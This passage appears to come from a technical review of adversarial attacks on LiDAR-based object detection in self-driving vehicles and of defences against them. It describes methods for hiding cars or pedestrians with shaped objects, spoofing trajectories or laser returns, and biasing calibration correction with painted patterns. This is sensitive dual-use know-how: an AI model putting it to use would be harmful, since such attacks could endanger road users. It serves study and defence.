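In the physical test, a car with a 64-beam LiDAR drove past a printed object designed to evade detection from several positions. Apollo, running on the recorded scans, missed the object in all 36 frames. It also missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames, so some of the effect comes from the difficulty of detecting any small object. The difference between 100% and 33% suggests that the shape also mattered. But each object seems to have had only one drive-by, and successive frames are very similar, so the result is closer to a single comparison than to 54 independent trials. The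 attack hid only the object itself, not a car.

*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* tried to hide whole cars by placing an object of the same shape on each roof. The attack succeeded on 77.3% of cars against PIXOR, a voxel detector that uses a top-down view of the scene. The rate was 57.5% against PointPillars and 32.3% against PointRCNN. PointRCNN almost never missed cars close to the sensor, which are the most urgent ones to detect.

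The paper reports no hardware test. It uses simulated objects in KITTI scans. The simulated beams follow the sensor's angles, but the simulation adds the object's points without removing any of the original ones, so a single ray can have returns from both the object and a wall behind it. The attack also counts as successful if the detector still finds the car but the bird's-eye-view IoU is 0.7 or less, so some of the 77.3% may be displaced boxes rather than missing cars.

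The paper also tested common objects. An unmodified couch on the roof gave a success rate of 23.3% against PIXOR. Deforming its surface by up to 3 cm, rotating it freely and shifting it by up to 10 cm raised the rate to 68.6%. The same kinds of change raised the rate for a chair only from 14.1% to 23.3%. Because the experiment combined deformation with rotation and shifting, the couch result doesn't establish that a 3 cm change in shape alone can hide a car. Rotating and shifting the unmodified couch in the same search would show how much the deformation added.

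### From a computed shape to cardboard

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues investigated in *AE-Morpher* (2024) why computed adversarial shapes often fail when a LiDAR scans them. The search for an adversarial shape puts the harmful changes at the corners of the surface mesh, but the beams mostly hit the faces between the corners. At long range, the beams are also too sparse to capture fine detail reliably. Their method keeps the parts of the shape that contribute most to the attack and turns them into flat surfaces, which the beams hit more reliably.

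Researchers took 200 shapes that had hidden a car 15 m away in digital tests and scanned them, along with simplified versions, in a driving simulator. The table shows the percentage that still hid the car.

| Detector and shape | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | 46.5 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 34.5 |
| PointPillars, simplified | 51.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 41.0 |
| PointRCNN, original | 38.5 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 |
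| PointRCNN, simplified | 41.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.5 |

More than half of the original shapes failed against PointPillars at the distance they were designed for. The simplified shapes did much better at 15 m, with a success rate of 84%, but this fell to 41% at 16 m. At 10 m, simplifying the shapes made little difference. A success rate measured at a single distance is therefore a poor guide to how well a shape would work as a vehicle approaches.

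In a second simulation, a vehicle running Apollo approached the target from 20 m away. Apollo missed the target in an average of 86% of frames with five simplified objects, compared with 71% with the originals. The 91.1% in the paper's abstract is the result for the most effective of the five. These five may also have been more effective than average, since many of the 200 failed at 16 m.

Seen from behind, the simplified objects still covered about 0.9 m², a third of the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. The originals covered 2.8 m², slightly more than the back of the car.

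Zhu and colleagues made the objects from cardboard and moved a 16-beam LiDAR slowly towards the target car from about 12 m away. When they ran PointPillars on the recordings, it missed the car in 71.4% of frames at night and in 80.8% during a daytime test with another car. The 71.4% figure comes from the night test alone, although the abstract gives it as an average. PointPillars consistently detected the car when it carried a plain piece of cardboard instead.

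The cardboard tests are good evidence that a shape can hide a real car from a real sensor. PointPillars missed the car in 71% of the night-time frames, but this doesn't mean that 71% of approaches would end in a collision, because a planner's response would depend on when the other 29% occurred. The sensor had far fewer beams than the 64 in the simulator. If its beams are 2° apart vertically, the rows of points are 42 cm apart at 12 m, and only three or four rows fall on a car 1.5 m high.

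Zhu and colleagues also coloured an object to mislead a camera-based detector at the same time as the LiDAR detector. In the simulator, Apollo missed the car in 75.6% of frames when it combined camera and LiDAR output. The real-world tests used LiDAR alone.

### Plain objects and inconsistent scores

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, argue that inconsistent methods make studies of adversarial objects hard to compare. Even the definition of "success rate" varies. In the rooftop study it is the share of initially detected cars that the detector then misses, while in *AE-Morpher*'s driving tests it is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car. Cheng and colleagues use it for the percentage fall in mAP.

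The measured effect of an attack also depends on how predicted boxes are compared with the true ones. An attack on Voxel R-CNN reduced mAP by about 30% when boxes were compared in three dimensions, but by only 15% when they were compared from above. One possible reason is that the detector treats the rooftop object as part of the car. If the box for a car 1.5 m high comes out 70 cm too tall, its IoU is 0.68 and it counts as a miss. The same box can be perfect when seen from above, in which case the planner would still have the car's exact position.

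They compared their optimised shapes with the plain sphere from which the search started. They designed the shapes on KITTI and tested them unchanged on simulated scans from CARLA. The table shows the percentage fall in 3D mAP for four of their five detectors, under the stronger of two versions of the attack in each case.

| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Optimised shape, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Optimised shape, CARLA |
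|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 61.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 46.1 |

On KITTI, the optimised shapes were clearly more harmful than the plain sphere. On CARLA, the sphere did as much damage as the optimised shapes to Voxel R-CNN and slightly more to PV-RCNN and SECOND. For these three detectors on CARLA, the whole effect seems to come from having a large object on the roof. A physical test of an optimised shape therefore needs a plain object of the same size as a control.

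Cheng and colleagues also tested whether noise weakens the attack. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably 20 cm, to simulated driving scenes. In a scene where another car cuts in ahead, the noise did not disrupt the attack. It lowered PointPillars' mAP from 0.36 to 0.17 when the car carried an optimised object, and raised it from 0.61 to 0.73 when there was no object. The improvement is strange for such strong noise, and may have occurred because clean simulated scans differ from the real ones on which PointPillars was trained.

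These experiments set the brightness of every point to zero, so they isolate the effect of geometry. The physical part of the study was a small demonstration with a printed object on a small car, and it has no reported success rate.

### Pedestrians carrying objects

In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used everyday objects to hide pedestrians from a detector. Their method searches for a combination of action, object and pose that hides the person. A text-to-3D model generates the person from a text description, a simulator scans the result, and the search adjusts the text to lower the detector's confidence. People can then recreate the scene with real objects.

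The field test used a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR, a much denser sensor than the one in the cardboard tests. Five people took part, and one of them carried the objects. Across six detectors, the attack succeeded 81.6% to 90.6% of the time when that person walked towards the vehicle and 72.0% to 83.2% of the time when the person walked across the sensor's view. The attack counted as successful only if the detector drew no box or a box with an IoU below 0.1, so a slightly displaced box did not count as a success.

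The search may explain only a small part of this result. In a comparison of search strategies, random combinations succeeded in 71.0% of cases on average, compared with 87.7% for optimised ones. Repeating the field test with random combinations would show how much optimisation adds on a real sensor. For road safety, the high success rate of random combinations is arguably more worrying than the attack, because pedestrians carry bulky objects every day.

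The field test also can't isolate the effect of geometry, because a carried object changes both the brightness and the positions of the returns. In one simulated scene, changing only the brightness of a pedestrian's points lowered PointRCNN's detection rate from 89.6% to 73.6%.

### A falsified trajectory

An attacker who falsifies the vehicle's trajectory shifts all the points in each slice of a LiDAR sweep together, much as an ordinary timing or pose error would.

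In their 2021 study of this attack, Li and colleagues replayed recordings from nuScenes. They divided each sweep into 100 slices and used PGD to compute a harmful error in the vehicle's pose for each slice, limiting position errors to 10 cm. They also tried random errors. The table shows PointRCNN's AP for the easiest cars, which was 47.4 without any error.

| What changes | Random error | Computed error |
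|---|---|---|
| Individual points | 30.1 | 16.4 |
| Vehicle position | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Vehicle position, along a smooth curve | not tested | 12.5 |
| Vehicle orientation | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Position and orientation | 5.7 | 0.2 |

The computed trajectory almost completely disabled the detector, but random trajectory errors alone removed 88% of its AP. The random position errors had a standard deviation of 10 cm, so on any one axis about a third of them exceeded the attacker's limit. If the random and computed errors had been the same size, the attack's advantage over random errors would probably have been larger.

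At the same standard deviation, random errors in the vehicle's position, which the points share, did far more damage than independent errors in the points.

The computed results are harder to interpret. An attacker who can move each point independently could reproduce any shift of a whole slice. If both attacks' limits apply to each axis, the attack on individual points should therefore be at least as harmful as the one on vehicle position. It was less harmful, which suggests that the search for harmful point shifts was weak. Li and colleagues instead attribute the difference to describing the attack through the vehicle's trajectory.

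The orientation errors may also be larger than they look. They were limited to 0.01, which, if the unit is radians, would move a point 50 m away by up to 50 cm. The limit seems to apply to each entry of a rotation matrix separately. Changing the entries independently can stretch or skew the points, which a real change in the vehicle's orientation would not do.

False satellite signals probably could not produce the unrestricted trajectory. Each slice has its own error, so the vehicle can appear to jump from 10 cm on one side of its path to 10 cm on the other within 5 milliseconds, a speed of 40 m/s that accelerometer readings would contradict. The smooth trajectory is more plausible. When only the position changed, it did nearly as much damage as the unrestricted one.

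Even the smooth version depends on an unrealistically long sweep time. The LiDAR in nuScenes takes 0.05 seconds per sweep, but annotations were available only every half second, so Li and colleagues treated each sweep as lasting half a second. Changing the position error by 20 cm in that time requires a speed error of 0.4 m/s. In a real sweep, the same change would require a speed error of 4 m/s, which the vehicle could detect more easily. The half-second window would be more realistic for a detector that merges ten sweeps.

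The attack can degrade a detector's performance even when the attacker has no access to that detector. Trajectories computed on PointRCNN lowered the mAP of an extended version of PointPillars from 35.4 to 14.8.

Li and colleagues did not spoof a receiver or attack a moving vehicle, but they cite earlier research in which false signals changed the position estimates of navigation systems. A convincing vehicle test would have to show that the false position is not rejected after comparison with the other motion sensors and is still harmful when it reaches motion compensation. A receiver that updates 20 times a second supplies only one position per 0.05-second sweep, so it couldn't directly set the pose of each of the sweep's 100 slices.

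### Injected and removed points

A laser attack adds false echoes or stops the sensor from recording real ones. The false points resemble interference from another car's LiDAR, and the gaps resemble ordinary missing returns, but an attacker concentrates these errors on one target.

Several groups have attacked real LiDAR sensors, and *ATLAS* summarises their results. The PLA-LiDAR attack injected up to 4,200 points and caused false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND. Another attack injected 16,000 points through electromagnetic interference. Sato and colleagues found that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking, and that an attack on a 20° sector could remove every point from a distant vehicle.

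At 20 m, a 20° sector is about 7 m wide, nearly four times the width of a car. The attack therefore removes the car along with much of its surroundings, without having to select the points that matter most to a detector. This is a far cruder change than gradient-based removal attacks make.

*ATLAS* is a simulation that applies these hardware measurements to 195 recorded drives from Waymo. To create a phantom vehicle, it copies the returns from a real one and places up to 1,000 points in the new scene. To hide a vehicle, it deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector, using removal rates Sato and colleagues measured. Each attack period lasts 3.2 seconds, long enough to affect detectors that combine many sweeps.

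In the experiments by Sato and colleagues, the attack equipment sometimes missed the LiDAR's pulses and failed to respond, at a rate that depended on the distance to the sensor. *ATLAS* uses their success rates at each distance to decide whether the removal attack works in a given sweep. If it doesn't, the whole vehicle reappears. Since these rates are averages over several vehicle speeds, the benchmark can't show how much harder the attack becomes as the target drives faster.

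Among nine detectors, those that performed better on ordinary data tended to withstand removal attacks better but accepted phantom vehicles more often. The rankings for the two attacks were almost opposite, with an R² of 0.87. *ATLAS* traces the weakness against phantoms to a common training method that pastes extra objects into scenes. Detectors trained this way may learn to accept any cluster of points shaped like a car, even if it doesn't fit its surroundings.

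These experiments support claims about phantom and missing vehicles. They give much weaker support to the claim that an attacker can move existing points by 2 cm in a computed pattern, because 2 cm is smaller than the known position errors of spoofing equipment.

### Material on the sensor window

An attacker with physical access to a LiDAR can also bend its beams by sticking tape over it. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes this "Perspective-Shift Attack", which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The tape can also be applied to a camera. Laskov reports no measurements of the shift or its effect on detection.

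Basic optics shows when this kind of attack would resemble an extrinsic calibration error. Suppose the sensor fires a beam in direction u, but the material rotates it by R before it travels a distance r to a surface. The surface is at p = r · R · u, while the software still assumes the original direction and reports

p′ = r · u = R⁻¹ · p

If R is the same for every beam, the whole point cloud rotates around the sensor, as it would if the sensor were mounted at the wrong angle.

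The match fails if the material covers only part of the window, because no single rigid transform can reproduce the effect. Points in the covered sector would shift while the rest stayed in place, and at the sector's edges the sensor would detect some surfaces twice and miss others.

Material that deflects beams upwards has a different effect from a calibration error, even if it completely surrounds a spinning sensor. A pitch error tilts the point cloud, so the road appears too low in front of the vehicle and too high behind it, or the reverse. Material that bends every beam upwards by the same angle makes the road appear too low in all directions, like the surface of a shallow cone.

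A tester could measure how well the attack matches a calibration error by scanning a stationary scene with and without the material and finding the rigid transform that best aligns the two scans. If the remaining differences are no larger than range noise, a calibration test with the same transform would reproduce the attack. If they are larger, the attack would need a separate test.

A mirror in the scene redirects the beams that strike it. If a beam travels 10 m to a mirror and another 5 m to a wall, the sensor reports a point 15 m away in the beam's original direction, behind the mirror. The mirror itself may produce no point. Windows and polished surfaces can cause the same error by accident.

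### Evidence for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Geometric effect | Strongest evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped object on a car | Adds a large surface to the car | Zhu and colleagues: PointPillars missed real cars in 71.4% and 80.8% of frames from a slowly moving 16-beam LiDAR | Tests at driving speed, with a denser sensor and a complete driving system |
| Objects carried by a pedestrian | Changes the person's outline and hides parts of the body | *OBJVANISH*: 81.6–90.6% success in a field test with a 128-beam LiDAR | A field comparison with randomly chosen objects, and tests from a moving vehicle |
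| Falsified trajectory | Moves all the points in a slice of the sweep together | Li and colleagues: AP fell from 47.4 to 0.2 in replayed recordings | Proof that false signals can produce a harmful trajectory on a vehicle |
| Laser interference | Adds or removes many points in one part of the scan | Hardware experiments summarised in *ATLAS*, including the removal of all points from a vehicle | Centimetre-level control over chosen points |
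| Material on the sensor window | Bends some or all of the beams | The Munich group's presentation, described by Laskov without measurements | The size of the shift and how closely a rigid transform reproduces it |

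## Matching defences to the source of error

A defence against one source of error may do nothing about another. Averaging over ten sweeps reduces range noise but not the error from a bent bracket. Recalibration corrects the bracket error, but it can't undo an attack that moves each point separately. A tester therefore has to know which error a defence targets, how much it helps and how it fails.

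### Training with range noise

Engineers can prepare a detector for range noise by training it on noisy scans. Pham and colleagues tried this with four of the detectors they had tested in SORBET. They kept the training set the same size but added uniform range errors across the whole cloud in 67% of the scans. The number of detections that changed under noise fell by 10.6% for Voxel R-CNN, 6.7% for PointPillars and 0.8% for PointRCNN. mAP for cars rose by 0.3 for Voxel R-CNN and 0.5 for PointPillars, but fell by 0.5 for PointRCNN. TED did not improve, but uniform noise across the cloud had not changed its detections before this training.

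These reductions must be relative, because before retraining the noise changed only 4.9% of Voxel R-CNN's detections. If the comparison uses the same noise, retraining lowered that figure to about 4.4%, and PointPillars' from 9.6% to about 9.0%. PointRCNN's reduction is about 18 obstacles out of 2,285, and its count already varied by four to seven between identical runs. Pham and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also did not retrain the detectors on clean scans as a control, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gain.

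Training with more realistic noise, where errors lie along the ray and grow with distance, might help more. But no training can remove a bias that all the points share, because if every range is 2 cm too long, the scan of a car looks just like a scan of a car 2 cm farther away.

Even a large reduction in failures from noise would give little protection against an attack. In the linear model, cutting the failure rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations away, an increase of only a third. In the earlier example with 1,000 points and typical noise of 2 cm, the attacker would have to move each point by about 1.1 mm instead of 0.85 mm.

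Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They trained eight detectors with PA-AUG, which adds random noise, drops points and mixes parts of different objects. Under a PGD attack with a 10 cm budget, the detectors kept an average of 47.9% of their mAP, compared with 47.3% when trained without PA-AUG.

### Detecting a misaligned LiDAR

When a vehicle drives straight ahead, a yaw error makes stationary objects seem to drift sideways.

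*FlowCalib* uses this effect to detect misalignment without a camera or motion sensor. The software removes ground points and moving objects, then estimates how each remaining point moved between sweeps (the scene flow). A network combines features learned from the flow with simple statistics, such as a histogram of flow directions, to determine whether the sensor is misaligned and about which axes.

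The table shows the results on nuScenes, with errors injected by software.

| Rotation error | Samples | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4°, counted as aligned | 714 | 73.8% |
| 0.5–1° | 217 | 79.7% |
| 1–2° | 109 | 79.8% |
| 2–5° | 627 | 90.3% |

The overall accuracy is 81.2%, but the network wrongly flagged 26% of the aligned samples. nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, so a vehicle that checked each one would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. A majority vote over ten seconds would reduce false alarms to about 1% if the mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, since successive frames show the same street.

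Voting would not help detect pitch errors. When pitch was the only error, the network flagged 24.7% of samples, slightly less than its false alarm rate for aligned sensors. It flagged 92.9% of samples with only a roll error and 95.7% with only a yaw error. According to the paper, this is because a pitch error produces a very uniform motion pattern, which is hard to recognise.

That explanation is doubtful, because a yaw error also produces a uniform pattern when the vehicle drives straight. If the vehicle moves by v, the apparent motion of every stationary point is

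flow = −R · v

where R is the rotation error. Yaw turns this vector sideways and pitch turns it up or down, but roll leaves it unchanged because the vector lies along the axis of rotation. Roll should therefore be the hardest error to detect on a straight road. The names of the axes may explain the discrepancy. In the nuScenes LiDAR's own coordinates, the y axis points forward, so a rotation about y, which many programs call pitch, is physically a roll. Anyone who uses the method should check this before deciding which axis needs another monitor.

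A ground-plane check could detect misalignment on the weak axis, since both roll and pitch tilt the road in the point cloud. *FlowCalib* also relies on the dataset's annotated boxes to remove moving objects. A vehicle on the road would have to use its own detections, which the misalignment may already have displaced.

### Estimating the error and correcting it

Xia and colleagues also estimate the rotation between the camera and the LiDAR. Their network takes a camera image and the LiDAR distances projected onto it, detects vehicles, and predicts the roll, pitch and yaw, each with an uncertainty. During training, they rotated the LiDAR points by random angles of up to 1° and taught the network to predict those angles. In use, the system averages the predictions over five seconds, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and updates the extrinsic calibration.

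On the company's own recordings, averaging reduced the mean yaw error from 0.024° to 0.014°. An error of 0.014° misplaces a car 350 m away by only 9 cm. The mean roll error fell from 0.070° to 0.045°. Roll is harder to estimate because it mainly moves points near the edges of the image, where there is often only sky or road. With an alarm threshold of 0.1°, 98.6% of alarms were correct and the system caught 96.5% of misalignments.

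Most of the gain in detection came from training rather than the correction. The table shows SpotNet's F1 with the LiDAR misaligned by up to 1°.

| Distance | Normal training | Training on misaligned data | Same training, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–300 m | 0.360 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| 300–400 m | 0.250 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| 400–500 m | 0.220 | 0.601 | 0.626 |

Training accounted for 94% to 99% of the improvement, but it lowered F1 on aligned data by one or two points. The correction may still matter for other software that uses the same extrinsics, such as mapping, but Xia and colleagues did not test that. They also did not apply the correction to a normally trained detector, which would have shown how much the correction helps on its own.

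Both parts of this defence rely on the camera being correctly aligned. If the camera's bracket has turned instead of the LiDAR's, the system rotates a correct point cloud to match the camera and puts every car in the wrong place. *FlowCalib* raises this objection to automatic calibration in general. A vehicle should therefore identify which sensor has moved before it corrects either one.

### When automatic correction makes the error worse

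A correction can also fail because the software finds the wrong transform. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested this on Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. Their corrector searches for the transform that best aligns depth edges in the point cloud with edges in the camera image. They injected mild errors (0.5° to 2° and 2 to 10 cm) and severe errors (5° to 10° and 20 to 35 cm).

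The table shows how the average error changed. A plus sign means that the correction made it worse.

| Images used | Injected error | Rotation error | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | +5.0° | +25 cm |
| 1 | Severe | −0.2° | +13 cm |
| 20 | Mild | +2.6° | +33 cm |
| 20 | Severe | −2.5° | +18 cm |

With a single image, the corrector increased the average error in mild cases from 1.25° to 6.24°. Ordinary scenes contain many image edges with no matching depth edge, such as those from shadows, foliage and road markings. In a diagnostic sample of mild cases, the search usually found a wrong transform that matched the edges better than the true one. When Ma and Yan started from a correct calibration on nuScenes, the corrector moved 8° to 10° away from it in more than 90% of scenes.

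They also count the severe case with 20 images as a failure, because the translation error grew and their combined score fell. That score treats one radian of rotation as equal to one metre of translation, which is appropriate for a point 1 m from the sensor. At 50 m, a 2.5° improvement in rotation corresponds to about 2.2 m, far more than the 18 cm increase in translation error. The correction might therefore have helped with distant objects, though it would still have left a rotation error of several degrees.

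To apply only the corrections that seem reliable, a vehicle would need a trustworthy confidence score. Ma and Yan measured how often a helpful correction scored higher than a harmful one, with 50% as chance and 70% as the target. With a single image, the original score reached 75% across mild and severe errors together but only 51% and 65% within the two groups, so it mostly distinguished severe errors from mild ones. With 20 images, they also tested a second score, based on whether searches from different starting points agreed. It did better than the original score for mild errors (81% against 39%) but worse for severe ones (76% against 88%). On a second set of recordings, it did better for both. They found no threshold for either score that accepted useful corrections and kept harmful ones acceptably rare.

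The damage can build up when software uses the corrected calibration repeatedly. In 15 further recordings, Ma and Yan estimated the vehicle's path by tracking image features and using LiDAR to measure their distances. The typical position error was 7.5 m with the uncorrected calibration, 4.5 m with the true calibration and 20.5 m when the system applied every correction. A guarded version rejected every correction, so its error remained 7.5 m.

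Reprojection error, a usual health check that measures how well tracked points line up with the image, would have missed the failure. It was slightly lower with the harmful corrections (1.94 pixels) than with the true calibration (1.98 pixels). The rate at which the software lost track of features would have been a better warning, since it was 1.2% with the harmful corrections and 0.2% with the true calibration.

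These results come from one fairly simple corrector, one camera and artificial errors. They don't contradict the much smaller estimation errors that Xia and colleagues achieved with a trained network. But any automatic corrector should have to pass the test that starts from a correct calibration, which is easy to run.

### If an attacker can influence the correction

Automatic calibration correction gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can shift the estimated yaw by 1° shifts the measured position of every car 50 m away by 87 cm, without controlling individual points. The false correction may also persist after the vehicle leaves the site of the attack.

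None of these studies tested such an attack, but the failures in ordinary scenes suggest how one might work. If shadows and foliage can mislead an edge-based corrector by accident, an attacker could paint a pattern whose edges best match the point cloud at a chosen wrong angle. On the back of a truck, the pattern could stay in view far longer than the five seconds over which Xia and colleagues average. Averaging would not remove the resulting steady bias, because it removes only errors that vary from frame to frame.

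Checking whether repeated searches agree might not help either. Agreement shows that one answer fits the scene best, and a well-designed pattern would make the wrong answer fit clearly better than the others.

Limiting the correction is a more dependable safeguard. If the software may change yaw by at most 0.2° between workshop visits, the attacker can shift a car at 50 m by no more than 17 cm. A larger estimate should trigger an alarm and a cautious driving mode instead of a correction. The software could also require evidence from different streets and methods that fail in different ways, such as scene flow and camera alignment. The drawback is that a real 1° error from an impact stays uncorrected until somebody inspects the vehicle.

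### Changing the scan before detection

A simple defence against gradient-guided attacks is to alter the scan so that the point shifts computed by the attacker no longer fit the detector. Zhang and colleagues rotated, enlarged or mirrored the point cloud, ran the detector, and reversed the change in the resulting boxes. They also tried adding noise, rounding coordinates and removing points.

They then repeated the PGD attack with an attacker who knew the defence. For a fixed rotation, the attacker only has to compute the shifts on the rotated scan. For random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy versions of the scan. The table gives the percentage of its mAP that PointPillars kept under an attack budget of 10 cm.

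| Change to the scan | Attacker doesn't know | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Rotation by 22.5° | 59.5 | 7.7 |
| Enlargement by 2.5% | 52.1 | 7.7 |
| Mirror image | 41.7 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 cm | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| Rounding to whole centimetres | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Removal of 5% of points at random | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Removal of outliers | 9.4 | 7.1 |

Rotating the point cloud works very well as a defence only when the attacker doesn't know about it. It probably works in that case because PointPillars relies heavily on each point's position within its pillar. Rotating or enlarging the cloud changes these positions and so disrupts the attack.

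A vehicle could choose a new secret angle for each sweep. The attacker would then need shifts that work at many angles, which should be harder, but Zhang and colleagues tested only a fixed angle. None of their defences helped much against an attack that removes the most important points. On average, detectors kept 62.3% of their mAP without a defence and 63.5% with the best one.

### Adversarial training

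Adversarial training adds attacked scans, with correct labels, to the training set. It changes the detector itself, so it doesn't depend on keeping a transformation secret. Zhang and colleagues generated the training examples with a 5 cm limit and used a single gradient step to save time.

For SECOND, mAP on unaltered scans fell from 69.6 to 65.6, while reported mAP on attacked scans rose from 49.3 to 85.0. The figure of 85.0 can't be relied on, because it would mean that the attack improved the detector by 19 points over its 65.6 on unaltered scans.

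The 85.0 may be the percentage of mAP retained, the measure used elsewhere in the study. The actual mAP would then be about 56, a gain of 6 or 7 points over the detector without adversarial training. Alternatively, the attack may have revealed where the objects were. The attacker computes the shifts from the annotated boxes, so the pattern of shifts contains information about object locations, which a network trained on one-step attacks can learn to use. Computing the attack from the detector's own predictions instead would test this explanation.

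Zhang and colleagues also propose a version that protects accuracy on clean scans by giving more weight to whichever type of scan has the higher loss. If the loss is 1 on clean scans and 2 on attacked ones, their formula gives the attacked scans about 70% of the weight. With this method, SECOND's mAP on clean scans rose to 70.4. The 77.3 reported for attacked scans has the same problem as before.

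Even if the gain is real, it may apply only to the attack in the training set. Training on 5 cm shifts won't necessarily help a detector recognise a car hidden by a cardboard object or by a laser that removes all the car's points.

### Purifying range images

Purification tries to remove the attack from the data before the main network receives it. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* does this for range images. Given an attacked image Yₙ, it looks for a cleaner image Yᵣ that minimises

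½ · |Yₙ − Yᵣ|² + λ · R(Yᵣ) + μ · |∇Yᵣ|²

The first term keeps the result close to the measured image. R is a learned measure of how much the result differs from a normal range image, and the last term penalises abrupt changes between horizontally neighbouring pixels. λ and μ set the balance between the terms. A small network carries out five rounds of this minimisation. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network it protects.

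The table shows IoU on SemanticKITTI at three attack strengths. The score without an attack is 0.647. ATOP is a larger purifier originally designed for photographs.

| Defence | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.501 | 0.469 | 0.417 |
| Adversarial training | 0.564 | 0.557 | 0.531 |
| ATOP | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.561 |
| New purifier | 0.609 | 0.593 | 0.575 |

The new purifier recovered 69% to 74% of the lost IoU. On a second dataset, SemanticPOSS, it recovered 57% to 59%, slightly less than the paper's claim of "over 60%". The average also doesn't show that the purifier was weaker on cars. Under the medium attack on SemanticPOSS, IoU for cars was 0.547 with the purifier and 0.671 with adversarial training.

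Purification recovered only 11% to 18% of the score lost to attacks on data from a demonstration vehicle's 16-beam LiDAR. The researchers used the network's own output on clean scans as the correct answer, so the score without an attack is 1 by definition. The attacks reduced it to between 0.325 and 0.437, and purification raised it to between 0.401 and 0.541.

The paper reports no attack by someone who knows about the purifier. Because the purifier is a network, a white-box attacker could treat it and the segmentation network as one model and compute gradients through both. What happened to the rotation defence is a good reason to test such an attack before relying on purification. The paper also does not report how the purifier affects clean scans, where smoothing could blur the edges of narrow objects such as pedestrians.

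### Certified bounds

A test can only show that the attacks somebody tried have failed. A certificate proves that no error within a stated limit can change the result. For a yaw error of up to 1°, it would state that

f(R(θ) · p) gives the correct answer for every θ from −1° to 1°

For independent shifts of up to 2 cm, it would have to cover every possible combination of shifts for all the points.

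*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, which calculates bounds on where each point can go during a rotation and carries those bounds through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class stays above the highest possible score for every other class, no rotation within the bounds can change the answer. The method certified 95.7% of point clouds against rotations of up to 60° in either direction. However, the network only had to name a single object, not find cars in a street.

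Randomised smoothing is better suited to large networks because it treats them as a black box. The system runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a share p of the copies gives the same answer, no displacement shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. This resembles the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the nearest error, but here it is a guarantee, because the system always answers by majority vote.

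Six calibration parameters are much easier to cover than thousands of coordinates. Suppose 99.9% of the noisy copies agree. If the noise rotates the whole scan in yaw with a standard deviation of 0.5°, the guarantee covers every yaw error up to 1.5°, however many points there are. If the noise moves each coordinate of 1,000 points by 2 cm, the guarantee covers a total displacement of 6.2 cm (the root sum of squares over all points), or 2 mm per point if all move equally. Guaranteeing 2 cm per point would take noise of about 20 cm per coordinate, which would make a car hard to recognise.

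The guarantee also needs many runs. To establish 99.9% agreement with 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4,600 copies that all agree. At the speed Pham and colleagues measured for PointPillars, this takes 1.5 to 2.5 minutes per scan, which is practical for testing but too slow to use while driving.

Another approach divides the range of errors into small cells and proves a bound for each. Dividing each of three angles into 20 steps gives 8,000 cells. Adding three translations, also with 20 steps each, gives 64 million. With 3,000 separate coordinates, even two steps each would give too many cells to check. Voxel boundaries make the proof harder, because a rotation of 0.1° moves a point at 50 m by 9 cm, far enough to cross a 5 cm voxel.

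Huang, Chu and colleagues (2024) extended smoothing to camera-LiDAR fusion in *COMMIT*. They certified both whether the model detects a car and how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, for rotations and shifts in scenes from the CARLA simulator. Certified results were up to 48.39% higher for fusion models than for models with one type of sensor.

A certificate that covers box overlap is more useful than one that covers only the class. For calibration error, it must use labels that stay fixed in the vehicle's coordinates, like any other calibration test.

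### Which safety standard applies

The threat model also determines which standard a manufacturer has to follow. ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, without any malfunction. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity.

The same 10 cm shift in a car's position can fall under any of them.

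| Cause of the shift | Standard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Range noise or calibration error within the specification | ISO 21448 | Failure rates in realistic conditions, and a search for conditions that cause failures |
| A failed clock that produces wrong timestamps | ISO 26262 | Proof that the vehicle detects the fault and reacts safely in time |
| Spoofed satellite signals or an edited point cloud | ISO/SAE 21434 | An assessment of the harm and of how feasible the attack is |

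A bent bracket doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it is a mechanical fault, not an electronic one. ISO 21448 still seems the closest match. Goelles and colleagues placed such faults under it in 2020, along with attacks, which the 2022 edition excludes. If the electronics that monitor the sensor's alignment fail, ISO 26262 applies to that failure.

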